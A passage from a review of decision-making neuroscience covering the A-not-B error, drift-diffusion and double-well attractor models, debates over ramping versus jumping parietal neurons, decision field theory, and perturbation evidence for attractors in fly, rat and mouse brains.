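When the experimenter looked at B, infants made clearly fewer errors in total, mainly because they corrected themselves sooner. Looking at A made little difference, perhaps because most infants were already reaching there. If misunderstanding the experimenter were the only cause of the error, looking at B should have prevented most first-trial errors, but 10 of the 16 infants still made one.

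Infants also looked up at the experimenter more often after reaching to the wrong well. Dunn and Bremner infer that the infants had expected to find the toy there, which would count against Diamond's view that they know the right place but can't stop their hand. This is weak evidence, because an infant who finds an empty well might look up for help whatever it had expected. A more telling result is that infants sometimes looked up even after finding the toy at B, but only if the experimenter had been looking at A, so they had evidently noticed the experimenter's gaze.

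Dunn and Bremner conclude that no single cause explains the error and that the dynamic account fits best, since it can treat gaze as one more input that shifts the balance between A and B. This is reasonable, but the account would have fitted a larger or smaller effect of gaze just as easily, because nobody had measured the strength of that input beforehand, whereas Clearfield and colleagues had at least ranked their cues.

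Many researchers now use the task instead to measure executive function, which includes holding information in mind, suppressing habitual responses and switching between rules. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (Ramos, Pereira and Baptista, 2026) reviews 53 papers that used it to assess these or related abilities in children up to two years old. The review excludes studies of object permanence, so it doesn't show how many researchers still side with Piaget.

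The papers contained 56 procedures, which differed in whether children reached or only looked, the number of hiding places, the length of the delay and the rule for switching from A to B. Ramos and colleagues warn that even small differences such as these can change how likely the error is. In Clearfield and colleagues' experiment, changing the underside of a lid cut the post-delay error rate from 81 to 33 per cent, so an infant's errors may reflect a dull cue as much as poor self-control.

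## How perceptual decisions form: accumulation, attractors or jumps

Mouse-tracking studies left it unclear whether people making a choice settle into one of two stable states or simply add up the evidence for each answer. Neuroscientists have studied this question with tasks in which evidence arrives gradually. In the most common one, a person or monkey watches a patch of flickering dots and reports whether some of them are moving together to the left or to the right, while the rest move at random. Experimenters make the task harder by reducing the share of dots that move together.

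### Adding up noisy evidence

The drift-diffusion model describes such a choice with a single number, x, which starts at 0. In each short interval dt it changes by:

dx = a·dt + σ·dW

The drift, a, is the average rate at which the evidence pushes x towards the correct answer. The term dW is a random step with an average of zero and a variance of dt, and σ is the strength of this noise. The observer answers correctly if x reaches an upper bound, B, before it reaches −B, and wrongly if it reaches −B first. The probability of a correct answer is:

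P = 1/(1 + e^(−2aB/σ²))

If a, B and σ all equal 1, with time in seconds, the exponent is −2. Since e^(−2) is about 0.135, P is 1/1.135, or 88 per cent. The average time to reach a bound is (B/a)·tanh(aB/σ²), which here is 0.76 seconds. Other drifts and bounds, with σ still at 1, give:

| Drift | Bound | Correct answers | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
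| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 s |

A weaker stimulus makes decisions slower and less accurate. A more cautious observer sets a higher bound, which also slows decisions but makes them more accurate. People and monkeys show both patterns.

The model also has a statistical justification. *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli* (Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) sets it out before extending the model to choices that depend on two stimuli. Suppose an observer calculates how many times more likely each new observation would be if the dots were moving right than if they were moving left, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. An observation that is three times as likely under "right" adds about 1.1. The observer stops when the total reaches an upper or lower limit. No other procedure reaches the same accuracy with fewer observations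 on average. When observations are frequent and each provides little evidence, the total follows the drift-diffusion equation.

However, the simple model predicts that errors take as long as correct answers, whereas real errors can be faster or slower. Researchers usually fix this by letting the drift and starting point vary from trial to trial, which improves the fit but removes the model's statistical justification.

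Two populations of neurons that inhibit each other can do the adding. Let their activities be y₁ and y₂, their inputs r₁ and r₂, their rate of decay λ and the strength of inhibition ρ:

dy₁ = (r₁ − λy₁ − ρy₂)dt + σ·dW₁

dy₂ = (r₂ − λy₂ − ρy₁)dt + σ·dW₂

Subtracting the second equation from the first shows that the difference D = y₁ − y₂ changes at the rate r₁ − r₂ − (λ − ρ)D, plus noise. If decay and inhibition are equal, the last term disappears and D accumulates the difference between the inputs, as x does. The network then has a line attractor, with the fine-tuning problem described earlier. If decay is stronger, the effect of old evidence fades, so late evidence counts most. If inhibition is stronger, any lead amplifies itself, so early evidence counts most.

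### Two populations in a double well

In 2002 Xiao-Jing Wang proposed a network of simulated spiking neurons that makes a choice through competition between two pools of excitatory neurons. One pool receives the evidence for left and the other the evidence for right. Neurons within a pool excite one another strongly, and both pools drive a shared group of inhibitory neurons that suppresses them. A small lead therefore grows until one pool fires at a high rate and the other at a low one. The winning pool can keep firing after the stimulus ends, so the network also stores its choice. *Changes of Mind in an Attractor Network of Decision-Making* (Albantakis and Deco, 2011) uses a version in which connections within a pool are 1.51 times the baseline strength and those between the pools are 0.87 times.

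Theorists reduce this network to two variables, the average activities of the two pools. As Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, describe it, the reduced system has an attractor for each choice and an unstable point between them. Trajectories follow nearly the same paths to the attractors on every trial, so the position along the path is enough to describe the decision. Prat-Ortega, Wimmer and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible categorization in perceptual decision making*, represent this position as a ball in a landscape of height:

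φ(x) = −μx − αx² + x⁴

Here μ is the average evidence and α sets the height of the ridge between the two valleys. x moves downhill at the rate μ + 2αx − 4x³. With α = 0.5 and x measured in units half as large, this becomes the expression x − x³ + h from the beginning, with h = 2μ. The evidence tilts the landscape towards the correct valley.

At h = 0.1, for example, the top of the ridge is at −0.10, so a decision that starts at 0 is already in the basin of the correct attractor, and only noise can carry it into the wrong one. The ridge is 0.16 above the floor of the wrong valley and 0.36 above the floor of the correct one. With a noise strength of 0.4, a switch takes about 35 time units on average from the wrong valley and about 370 from the correct one, so most switches are corrections.

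### Early evidence, late evidence and changes of mind

Experimenters can measure how much each moment of a stimulus influences people's choices by making the stimulus strength fluctuate at random and relating the fluctuations to the choices. In the drift-diffusion model, once the accumulated evidence x reaches a bound, later evidence has no effect, so early evidence counts most. Larger fluctuations make x reach a bound sooner, which gives early evidence even more weight.

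Early evidence also counts most in the double well when fluctuations are small, because the state stays in whichever valley it enters first. Larger fluctuations can push the state back over the ridge, and late evidence then counts most because it determines the last crossing. A longer stimulus has the same effect because it allows more time for crossings. Prat-Ortega and colleagues found a range between these extremes in which the whole stimulus affects the choice.

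Within this range, larger fluctuations should sometimes *improve* accuracy. If P₀ is the probability of entering the correct valley first, p_C the probability of correcting a wrong start and p_E the probability of abandoning a correct one, accuracy is:

P = P₀(1 − p_E) + (1 − P₀)p_C

Suppose the state enters the correct valley first on 70 per cent of trials. It then switches valleys on 40 per cent of the trials that began in the wrong one, but on only 4 per cent of those that began in the correct one. These switches raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent (0.70 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.40). In the drift-diffusion model, larger fluctuations only reduce accuracy.

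Prat-Ortega and colleagues tested the shift from early to late evidence on data from an earlier experiment, in which 21 people judged the brightness of stimuli lasting 1, 2, 3 or 5 seconds. People relied more on early evidence in short stimuli and on late evidence in long ones. The original researchers suggested that people combine evidence differently when a stimulus lasts longer. But when given the same fluctuations that people had seen, the double-well model reproduced the shift with the same parameters at every duration.

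They also fitted the model to an experiment in which nine people judged two 120-millisecond bursts of motion, separated by up to about a second. The length of the gap did not affect accuracy, and the second burst influenced choices slightly more than the first. In the model, the state stays in a valley during the gap, and the second burst can then correct an initial error. A perfect integrator with the same internal noise would become steadily less accurate as the gap lengthened.

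These results are a problem for a drift-diffusion model in which reaching a bound ends accumulation permanently. Two other kinds of model can also produce both early and late weighting, as Prat-Ortega and colleagues acknowledge, so the results don't single out the double-well model. The predicted rise in accuracy is more distinctive, but the researchers did not run an experiment to test it.

Changes of mind are of limited use for choosing between the models. In 2009 Arbora Resulaj and colleagues had people report the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets. The dots disappeared when the hand started to move, yet people occasionally turned back towards the other target. Corrections were most common at intermediate levels of difficulty. Resulaj and colleagues explained the changes of mind by proposing that accumulation continues after the first decision, because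 evidence from the last few hundred milliseconds of viewing comes too late to affect that decision. If this evidence carries x to another bound, the person turns back.

Albantakis and Deco reproduced the changes of mind with Wang's network, even though a state that has settled into an attractor should be hard to dislodge. They assumed that the hand starts moving when one pool's firing rate crosses a fairly low threshold, before the network has settled. They also had to set the inputs so that the network was close to a bifurcation, where both pools can fire at high rates for a while. They adjusted the parameters by hand, and the network still made slightly more corrections than people did. Both accounts can explain changes of mind, but each needs an extra assumption.

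### Ramps and jumps in parietal neurons

Many recordings of neurons during decisions come from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the monkey's parietal cortex where neurons become active before the eyes move to a particular place. Averaged over many trials, their firing rate rises gradually while the monkey watches the dots, and rises faster when the motion is stronger. Many neuroscientists took this rise to reflect accumulating evidence.

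Averaging can also create a ramp that no single trial contains. Suppose a neuron's firing rate jumps from 20 to 40 spikes per second at a random moment between 200 and 600 milliseconds. The rate on each trial is always either 20 or 40, but the average across trials rises in a straight line, passing 30 at 400 milliseconds, when the jump has happened on half of the trials.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted both kinds of model to the spikes of 40 neurons whose average activity ramped. The firing rate drifted noisily until it reached a bound in the ramping model, while in the jumping model it jumped once, up or down, at a time that varied from trial to trial. The jumping model fitted 31 of the 40 neurons better. It also better predicted the changes in how much responses varied between trials,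 which the ramping model predicted less accurately than a constant would have.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains"*, thought the comparison was biased against the ramping model, because ramps had to start at a fixed time while the timing of jumps could vary. The monkey was no more accurate when it watched for 1,000 milliseconds than when it watched for 500, so it had probably used only a short stretch of the evidence, which they estimated at between 70 and 310 milliseconds. If that stretch began at a different time on each trial, a short ramp would look much like a jump.

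They also cited experiments in which a monkey saw a series of shapes, each evidence for one of two answers. The neurons changed their firing by a graded amount after each shape. If each neuron jumped only once, later shapes should have had less effect, because the neuron would probably have jumped already. However, the effect did not diminish.

In *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains"* (2016), Latimer's group replied that these points did not alter their finding that jumps described most of their neurons better than drift to a bound. That finding holds for the models they compared, but Shadlen and colleagues had objected that the ramping model used in the comparison was a poor example of ramping models.

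In a further critique, *Cause for pause*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) proposed ramping models in which firing rates also had a lower limit, and argued that these fitted about half of the neurons better. In *Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking*, Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) then found that a more flexible ramping model accounted for roughly as many neurons as jumping did. In many of those neurons, the fitted ramp was so noisy that it was hard to distinguish from a jump. Spikes from one neuron at a time may contain too little information to show whether firing rates ramp or jump.

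Recording many neurons at once lets researchers follow their combined activity through a single decision. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded from as many as 203 parietal neurons at once in two monkeys. On single trials, a weighted sum of the neurons' activity wandered up and down as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Its variance grew with time, and the correlations between its earlier and later values closely matched those of accumulated noise, although the comparison included one adjustable parameter. The weighted sum also predicted the monkey's choice and reaction time.

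This is strong evidence that the population accumulates gradually in that task. Individual neurons could still jump, as Latimer and colleagues had pointed out, because the summed activity of many neurons that jump at different times is a ramp. Brain areas may also behave differently from one another. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) compared the parietal area with the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps to trigger eye movements. The two areas had similar average activity but different dynamics on single trials, and the colliculus produced a large burst that began about 150 milliseconds before the eyes moved.

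### Twelve rats and a train of clicks

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, estimated the dynamics of a decision from neural recordings instead of starting with a model. They trained rats to keep their noses in a central port for 1.5 seconds while loudspeakers on the left and right played clicks. The clicks continued for 0.2 to 1 second at an average total rate of 40 per second, and the split between the sides ranged from 39:1 to 26:14. A rat received water for then turning to the side that had produced more clicks. Probes in 12 rats recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in six regions of the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex.

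The researchers assumed that the neurons' activity reflects a small number of hidden variables, z, which obey:

dz/dt = F(z, u) + noise

Here u represents the clicks. A neural network learned F from the spikes and the times of the clicks, without information about which way the rat turned. When there is no click, the state moves according to F(z, 0), the autonomous dynamics. The extra movement that a click causes, F(z, u) − F(z, 0), is the input-driven part. Because the clicks came at random times, the recordings contained many examples of both kinds of movement.

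Two hidden variables were enough to describe the activity. At first the state moved mainly in response to the clicks, which pushed it in one direction or the other, while the autonomous dynamics were slow. In the session that Luo and colleagues describe in detail, the average trajectory was nearly straight for about 330 milliseconds. It then turned sharply, and the autonomous dynamics carried it in a largely perpendicular direction, with little further influence from the clicks. This sequence was consistent across rats and sessions.

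This pattern differs from three established proposals. The first is a neural version of the drift-diffusion model, a line attractor with a point attractor at each end. The second is the pair of attractors in Wang's network, joined by a path along which the state moves slowly. The third is the line attractor that Mante and colleagues found in their trained network, where evidence pushes the state off the line at an angle and the network's own dynamics bring it back. In all three, autonomous dynamics keep the state close to a line from the start, whereas in the rats the state could initially move in two dimensions.

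To compare the proposals directly, Luo and colleagues built a restricted version of their method that could represent any of the three but little else. In 27 sessions, it predicted average responses on held-out trials less well than the unrestricted version did. In tests on simulated data, one setting of the restricted version failed to recover a line attractor present in the data, so they added another setting. This also predicted the real data less well than the unrestricted version.

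The comparison is evidence against these three arrangements, not against attractors in general. Luo and colleagues note that along the average trajectory, the dynamics resemble those of two competing attractors, with an unstable point at the start and a stronger pull farther out. They map the flow only in regions that simulated one-second trials visited often, so the map may not show where the flow eventually leads.

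They suspected that the turn marks the moment when a rat commits to a decision. To estimate when this happens on each trial, they used a simpler model in which evidence accumulates to a bound, as in the drift-diffusion model. Each neuron has one weight relating its firing to the evidence before the bound is reached and another for afterwards. The researchers counted a rat as committed once the model put the probability that the evidence had reached a bound above 0.8.

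They detected a commitment in 34.7 per cent of trials. Its timing varied widely, and it sometimes came more than a second before the rat moved. For the main test they used 9,397 trials in which the commitment occurred at least 0.2 seconds after the clicks began and at least 0.2 seconds before they ended. The clicks affected the rat's choice before the commitment, but their influence fell abruptly to zero afterwards. Rats were also less accurate on trials without a detectable commitment, as the model predicted.

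The test is less independent than it looks, because the simpler model uses the clicks and the rat's choice, as well as the spikes, to estimate when the bound is reached and clicks stop affecting the decision. The estimated commitment time may therefore tend to fall just after a run of clicks that agrees with the choice, which would make earlier clicks look more influential than later ones. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the spikes made the estimates far more precise, but estimating the commitment time from spikes alone would be a stricter test.

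It is also unclear what happened in the other two-thirds of trials. In some, the rat may have committed without the method detecting it, and in others it may have kept listening to the end. Luo and colleagues recorded the turn but did not try to trigger or prevent it, so they cannot show that it causes a rat to ignore later clicks.

Their simpler model can reconcile ramps with jumps. A neuron with equal weights before and after commitment ramps up and then levels off. A neuron with most of its weight after commitment seems to jump, and one with most of its weight before rises and then declines. Of the 3,059 neurons they sorted this way, 36 per cent had roughly equal weights, 14 per cent had more weight after commitment and 50 per cent had more before it.

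Accumulation also differs between brain regions. In *Neural population dynamics underlying evidence accumulation in multiple rat brain regions*, DePasquale, Brody and Pillow (2024) fitted a separate accumulator to each of three areas in rats doing the click task. A frontal area behaved like the unstable accumulator described above, in which early evidence counts most, while part of the striatum added up the clicks almost perfectly and its provisional choice changed more often. None of the three matched the accumulator that best described the rats' behaviour. The data cover only 141 neurons, with never more than five recorded together, so these differences need confirming, but they suggest that a model fitted to an animal's choices may not describe any one part of its brain.

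### One barrier in the premotor cortex

Genkin and colleagues reached a conclusion closer to Wang's. Two monkeys looked at a checkerboard of red and green squares and touched a target of whichever colour was more common, as soon as they were ready. The researchers recorded from the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, and described the decision with one hidden variable moving through a landscape Φ:

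dx/dt = −D·dΦ/dx + √(2D)·noise

Here D determines the strength of the noise. They estimated the shape of the landscape from the spikes instead of choosing it in advance. At the same time, they estimated each neuron's tuning curve, which relates its firing rate to x and could have any shape.

For almost all neurons, the landscape sloped down towards the correct choice and had a single barrier on the way to the wrong one. The double well at h = 0.1 has the same shape. The slope was steeper and the barrier higher when the checkerboard was easy. The method also gave this shape when applied to simulated spikes from Wang's network.

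The neurons' average responses differed widely, mostly because their tuning curves differed. A model in which all neurons recorded together shared the same x explained their spikes about as well as separate models for each neuron. Using only the spikes, the shared model typically predicted one monkey's choices with 90 per cent accuracy and the other's with 73 per cent. Genkin and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a mixture of ramping and jumping neurons because they assumed too simple a relation between firing rate and the state of the decision.

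The researchers behind the two 2025 studies interpret a change of direction differently. Luo and colleagues take it to mean that, at commitment, neurons change how they encode the decision. Genkin and colleagues argue that the decision follows a single curved path through state space, and that approximating the curve with straight lines makes the code appear to rotate.

Luo and colleagues respond that this kind of method cannot yet separate the effect of incoming evidence from the circuit's own dynamics. This is a serious limitation here because the checkerboard did not change during a trial, so the slope of the landscape combines the effect of the stimulus with the pull of any attractor. The studies also differ in species, brain area and task. The monkeys could respond at once, whereas the rats had to wait, which gave them time to commit before moving. Applying both methods to the same recordings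 would show how much of the disagreement comes from the analysis.

*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (Zylberberg and Shadlen, preprint, September 2026) suggests that the task itself shapes the dynamics. Zylberberg and Shadlen trained two monkeys to watch moving dots and report separately when they had decided and what they had decided. A monkey first looked at a neutral target to report that it had decided, which made the dots disappear, and only later looked at another target to report their direction. In recordings of 3,566 parietal neurons, largely different groups predicted the two reports, and their patterns of activity were almost perpendicular in state space.

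The two patterns were nevertheless coupled. From 200 to 300 milliseconds after the motion began, fluctuations in the activity related to direction increasingly predicted later fluctuations in the activity related to stopping. A single drift-diffusion model also described the monkeys' choices and reaction times well. So and colleagues conclude that one accumulation process can drive separate representations for separate actions. If so, earlier parietal recordings may have shown a single decision variable partly because the monkeys reported the whole decision with one eye movement.

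### Decision field theory

Dots and clicks have a correct answer, but a choice between two cars may not. Busemeyer and Townsend introduced decision field theory, in which preferences build up until one crosses a threshold, for choices of this kind in 1993. Robert Roe joined them in 2001 to extend it to three or more options. In that version, preferences change at each step by:

P(t + 1) = S·P(t) + V(t + 1)

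P lists the current preference for each option. V lists how much better or worse each option looks than the average of the others on the attribute the person is currently considering. Attention shifts at random between attributes, so V changes from step to step. The matrix S determines how much of each preference carries over to the next step and how strongly the options inhibit one another. Similar options inhibit each other most.

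Suppose a buyer compares an economical car, A, with a comfortable one, B. A dealer then adds a decoy, D, which is slightly worse than A in both respects:

| Car | Economy | Comfort | V when considering economy | V when considering comfort | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −1.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

If the buyer pays equal attention to both attributes, A and B look equally good on average. Suppose 90 per cent of each preference carries over to the next step, and A and D inhibit each other with a strength of 0.05, while B is too different from either to be affected. Preference for D becomes negative, which turns its inhibition of A into a boost, so A benefits from being close to D. After two steps, the average preference is 0.50 for A and 0.475 for B. If deliberation never stopped, it would settle at about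 6.7 for A and 2.5 for B.

Psychologists call this the attraction effect. Joel Huber and colleagues demonstrated it in 1982, and it contradicts any account in which each option has a fixed value and adding an option can only take choices away from the others. The theory also predicts a similarity effect, in which a new car that resembles A and is just as good takes more buyers from A than from B. A and the new car both do well when attention is on economy, so they split those buyers. Finally, the theory predicts a compromise effect, in which an option gains when it lies between two extremes. The middle option inhibits both extremes, so preferences for the extremes tend to rise and fall together, and the extremes compete for the same buyers.

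Producing all three effects with one mechanism was a considerable success. The theory also implies that the attraction and compromise effects take time to develop, as the growing gap between A and B illustrates. Jonathan Pettibone found in 2012 that both effects were weaker when people had to choose quickly.

The main rivals to decision field theory are also models of accumulation. Marius Usher and James McClelland objected in 2004 that neurons cannot fire at negative rates, so a disliked option should not be able to increase the preference for a similar one. In their model, preferences cannot fall below zero, and the attraction and compromise effects arise because people give more weight to disadvantages than to advantages. But in 2013 Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues found the attraction, compromise and similarity effects when people judged the areas of rectangles, a task in which fear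 of loss seems unlikely to play a part. In 2014, Trueblood, Scott Brown and Andrew Heathcote proposed a simpler model in which the preference for each option rises towards a threshold at a steady rate, without inhibiting the others. They reported that it fitted their data better than decision field theory.

No model has clearly outperformed the others since. In 2018, Brandon Turner and colleagues fitted four of them to choices between consumer goods and between shapes, then tested combinations of their mechanisms. Inhibition between options, extra weight for disadvantages and comparing options in pairs all improved the fit, which suggests that each theory is partly right. In 2014, Nicolas Berkowitsch and colleagues compared decision field theory with the models that economists commonly use. They found that it had no clear advantage for ordinary product choices but did better when they designed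 the options to produce context effects.

Those effects are less general than the early experiments suggested. Shane Frederick and colleagues reported in 2014 that the attraction effect usually disappeared when people saw pictures of the options or experienced them directly, instead of reading numerical ratings.

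## Are there attractors in the brain, and how would one know?

Good laboratories have drawn different conclusions about attractors from neural recordings in rats and monkeys making decisions. This is partly because researchers record a circuit's activity but not all of its inputs, and circuits with quite different dynamics can produce the same activity if their inputs differ.

### Three systems, one trajectory

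Suppose that activity x in some brain area rises from 0 and levels off at 1, following the curve x = 1 − e^(−t). Any of these systems could be responsible:

dx/dt = −x + input

dx/dt = input

dx/dt = x − x³ + input

The first decays, the second is a perfect integrator and the third is the bistable system with attractors at −1 and 1. The decaying system follows the curve if it receives a constant input of 1. The integrator follows it if the input starts at 1 and fades as e^(−t). The bistable system needs an input that starts at 1, reaches zero after about one time unit and is then slightly negative for a while. An experimenter who sees only x can't tell which system produced the curve, however precise the recording.

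A push can separate them. Suppose x has settled at 1 and the experimenter suddenly moves it to 0.8, or all the way to −0.5, without changing the input:

| System | Input once x has settled | x three time units after a push to 0.8 | x three time units after a push to −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decaying | 1 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Integrator | 0 | 0.80 | −0.50 |
| Bistable | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

The effect of the small push persists only in the integrator. It fades in both the decaying and bistable systems, so distinguishing those two requires a push large enough to cross the ridge at 0.

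The test assumes that the input to the recorded area stays the same. If a second brain area responds to the push by sending a correcting signal, the recorded area will seem to have an attractor of its own, when the attractor belongs to the two areas together.

*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a method for recordings in which the state is hidden. In its model, stimulation overrides a variable's usual dynamics, so the variable depends on the stimulation and not on its own past. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, recordings made with such stimulation determine the hidden variables and their dynamics, except for the variables' order, scale and zero points.

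They tried the method on simulated versions of the decaying, integrating and bistable systems, each with two hidden variables. Forty 20-second runs contained about 600 pushes. A linear model recovered the decaying system and the integrator but merged the bistable system's two valleys into one. A nonlinear model recovered all three. In the bistable case, the nonlinear model's accuracy in inferring the hidden state rose from near chance with no pushes to nearly perfect with 600. Varying the strength of the pushes also helped, more than varying their timing did.

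A model can reproduce the recorded activity almost perfectly while getting the dynamics wrong, so a close fit is poor evidence for an attractor. The model's ability to predict a whole run from its starting state was a much better guide to whether it had the dynamics right.

So far, Tolle and colleagues have distinguished the three systems only in simulation. On real recordings from a macaque and from one person with epilepsy, the nonlinear model predicted responses to electrical stimulation better than the linear one, which suggests nonlinear dynamics but does not identify an attractor. The proof also requires stimulation to override a variable's past, but a current may only add to existing activity. In their simulations, the method still worked when this requirement was not fully met.

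Wrong assumptions about single neurons can also make estimates of the dynamics less accurate. Many methods treat spikes as random events that don't depend on earlier spikes, although real neurons fire in bursts and pause after a spike. *Identifying Latent Neural Dynamics with Recognition-Parametrised Gaussian Process Dynamical Systems* (Rosinski, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids specifying how the hidden state produces spikes. With simulated neurons that fired in bursts or paused after spiking, it recovered the dynamics better than a similar method that made the usual assumption.

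If researchers have not stimulated a circuit, they can treat random differences between trials as small natural perturbations. These are less reliable than artificial perturbations because slow fluctuations from elsewhere make the recorded area's memory look longer than it is.

### The fly's compass

Khona and Fiete call attractor networks a singular success in explaining how brains hold information and correct errors. The best example is probably a fruit fly's sense of direction. The fly has "compass" neurons arranged around a ring-shaped structure in the middle of its brain. At any moment one stretch of the ring is active, and this bump of activity moves around the ring as the fly turns. The bump keeps tracking the fly's heading in darkness and stays put when the fly stands still.

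Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, imaged these neurons in flies flying with their heads fixed, and used light to create an artificial bump of activity elsewhere on the ring. The new bump replaced the old one. As the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) explains, the ring cannot represent north and southwest at the same time. The circuit also maintained the new bump, which is hard to explain if each neuron simply follows its own input from the eyes, since the artificial bump should then have faded and the original returned.

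The experiment left open whether the ring is continuous. A small network would normally have only a few stable headings, and the bump should drift to the nearest one when the fly stops turning. In *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024) looked for this drift in flies walking on a floating ball in the dark. They compared the bump's position before and after each pause longer than 300 milliseconds. Most drifts were close to zero, and the bump showed no preference for particular headings. In several flies, it also followed slow turns smoothly.

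They then worked out how such a small network could do this. Only some of the neurons are active at once, and with the right connection strengths the active ones form a short line attractor. As the bump moves, one neuron becomes inactive and another becomes active, and the short line attractors connect to form a ring. In a model with N neurons, this happens at exactly N − 3 strengths of excitation between neighbouring neurons. With six neurons, these strengths are 12, 4 and 2.4. At strengths of 6 or 3, the bump gets stuck at a few headings.

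The drawback is that the network becomes sensitive to noise and to small errors in its connections, and the recordings don't show how a fly keeps those connections accurate. The recordings also can't rule out very shallow valleys, because the bump could drift too slowly to notice during pauses of a few seconds.

### The doughnut of the grid cells

A grid cell in a rat's entorhinal cortex fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Cells in the same module share the lattice's spacing and orientation, but their firing places are shifted relative to one another. The module's activity therefore returns to its starting pattern when the rat walks one spacing along the lattice in either of two independent directions. Because both directions loop back, the module's possible activity patterns form a surface like that of a doughnut.

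Richard Gardner, Erik Hermansen and colleagues recorded hundreds of grid cells at once in three rats and reported in 2022 that the activity of a grid-cell module has the shape of a doughnut's surface. They treated the activity at each moment as a point and used a method from topology to count the loops and enclosed cavities in the resulting cloud of points. The cloud had two independent loops and one cavity, as a doughnut's surface does.

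This alone would not show that the circuit has an attractor. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, point out that such a shape can come from the circuit's own dynamics or from the variable that the neurons encode. The lattice would produce a doughnut even if each cell merely received an input tied to the rat's position. Gardner and colleagues therefore also looked at sleeping rats, whose position was not changing. The doughnut was still there, and each cell kept its place on it. Rishidev Chaudhuri and colleagues reported in 2019 that heading neurons in mice likewise keep their ring-shaped activity in dreaming sleep.

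The doughnut shape persists during sleep, so it can't come only from walking across a floor. But another brain area could have the attractor and pass the pattern on. Gardner and colleagues did not push the activity off the doughnut to see whether it came back, so the evidence is weaker here than for the fly.

*Spatial reasoning via recurrent neural dynamics in mouse retrosplenial cortex* makes a looser version of the same argument. Pairs of neurons that fired together before a mouse had identified a landmark mostly still fired together afterwards, and the correlations were preserved about as well as in a trained network (0.74 versus 0.73). Stable internal dynamics would produce this pattern, but so would steady shared inputs.

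### Two plans in mouse motor cortex

Hidehiko Inagaki, Lorenzo Fontolan and colleagues (2019) trained mice to lick to the left or the right after a delay. During the delay, activity in a frontal area involved in planning the lick moved towards one of two endpoints, one for each direction. They then briefly disturbed the area with light. Activity usually went back to the endpoint it had been heading for, but occasionally it went to the other one and the mouse licked the wrong way.

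These results match the bistable row of the table. An integrator would have kept the displacement, and a decaying system with an unchanged input would always have returned to the same place. The switches are the strongest evidence because they connect the two endpoints to what the mouse did next.

The location of the attractor is less clear. Nuo Li and colleagues found in 2016 that when they silenced this frontal area on one side of the brain, its activity recovered with input from the other side, and cutting the fibres between the hemispheres prevented this. Zengcai Guo and colleagues reported in 2017 that silencing part of the thalamus shut down the frontal activity. The two stable states may therefore belong to a loop through several areas, none of which would have them on its own.

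### A line in the hypothalamus

Stimulating selected cells allows a stricter test because the experimenter can decide which way to push the neural activity. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (Vinograd et al., 2024) reports such a test in male mice, in a region of the hypothalamus involved in aggression. A head-fixed mouse first watched two other males fight. A model fitted to its neural activity had two directions in state space, one in which activity changed slowly and another in which it faded fast. The researchers then removed the fighting mice and used a laser to activate five neurons at a time for two seconds.

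When the five neurons belonged to the slow direction, activity rose with each pulse, sank a little over the next 20 seconds and stayed above its earlier level. When they belonged to the fast direction, activity rose and then returned to its earlier level. In the best control, the researchers moved the state along the line with the slow neurons, then pushed it off the line with the fast ones. The state returned to its new position on the line, not the original one. Activating randomly chosen neurons moved the state in neither direction.

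No fight was going on during the stimulation, so the sight of one cannot explain why the activity lasted. Slow neurons that the laser had not targeted also accumulated the pulses, even those more than 50 micrometres from a target, so the memory does not depend only on something inside the stimulated cells. Activity also faded more slowly in mice whose slow neurons influenced one another more strongly (r² = 0.87, in eight mice).

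The experiment does not rule out a leak. Vinograd and colleagues give a range of about 50 to 200 seconds for the network's time constant. If it is 50 seconds and each pulse adds one unit, the amounts left 20 seconds after the first, second and third pulses would be 0.67, 1.12 and 1.42, so a leaky system also climbs, in shrinking steps. The measured activity stopped climbing after the third pulse. The researchers take this as a sign that the line has an end, but a leak may have contributed.

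A slow leak would also require much less precision. By the earlier feedback formula, τ/(1 − w), neurons whose effects last 0.1 seconds need a gain of 0.999 to achieve a time constant of 100 seconds. If each effect lasts 20 seconds, a gain of 0.8 is enough. The researchers' simulations also needed connections about that slow, which they suspect work through neuropeptides. If they are right, slow chemistry produces much of the persistence that theorists usually attribute to finely tuned feedback.

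It is also less certain that the line attractor corresponds to an emotional state. The experiment mainly tested the dynamics, since stimulating the neurons produced no obvious change in the behaviour of the head-fixed mice.

Female mice provide some independent support. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, researchers briefly inhibited the same region in freely moving females. Activity left the line, then returned to the nearest point on it, wherever it had started. The position therefore survives a disturbance, though another area could have stored it during the inhibition and then restored it.

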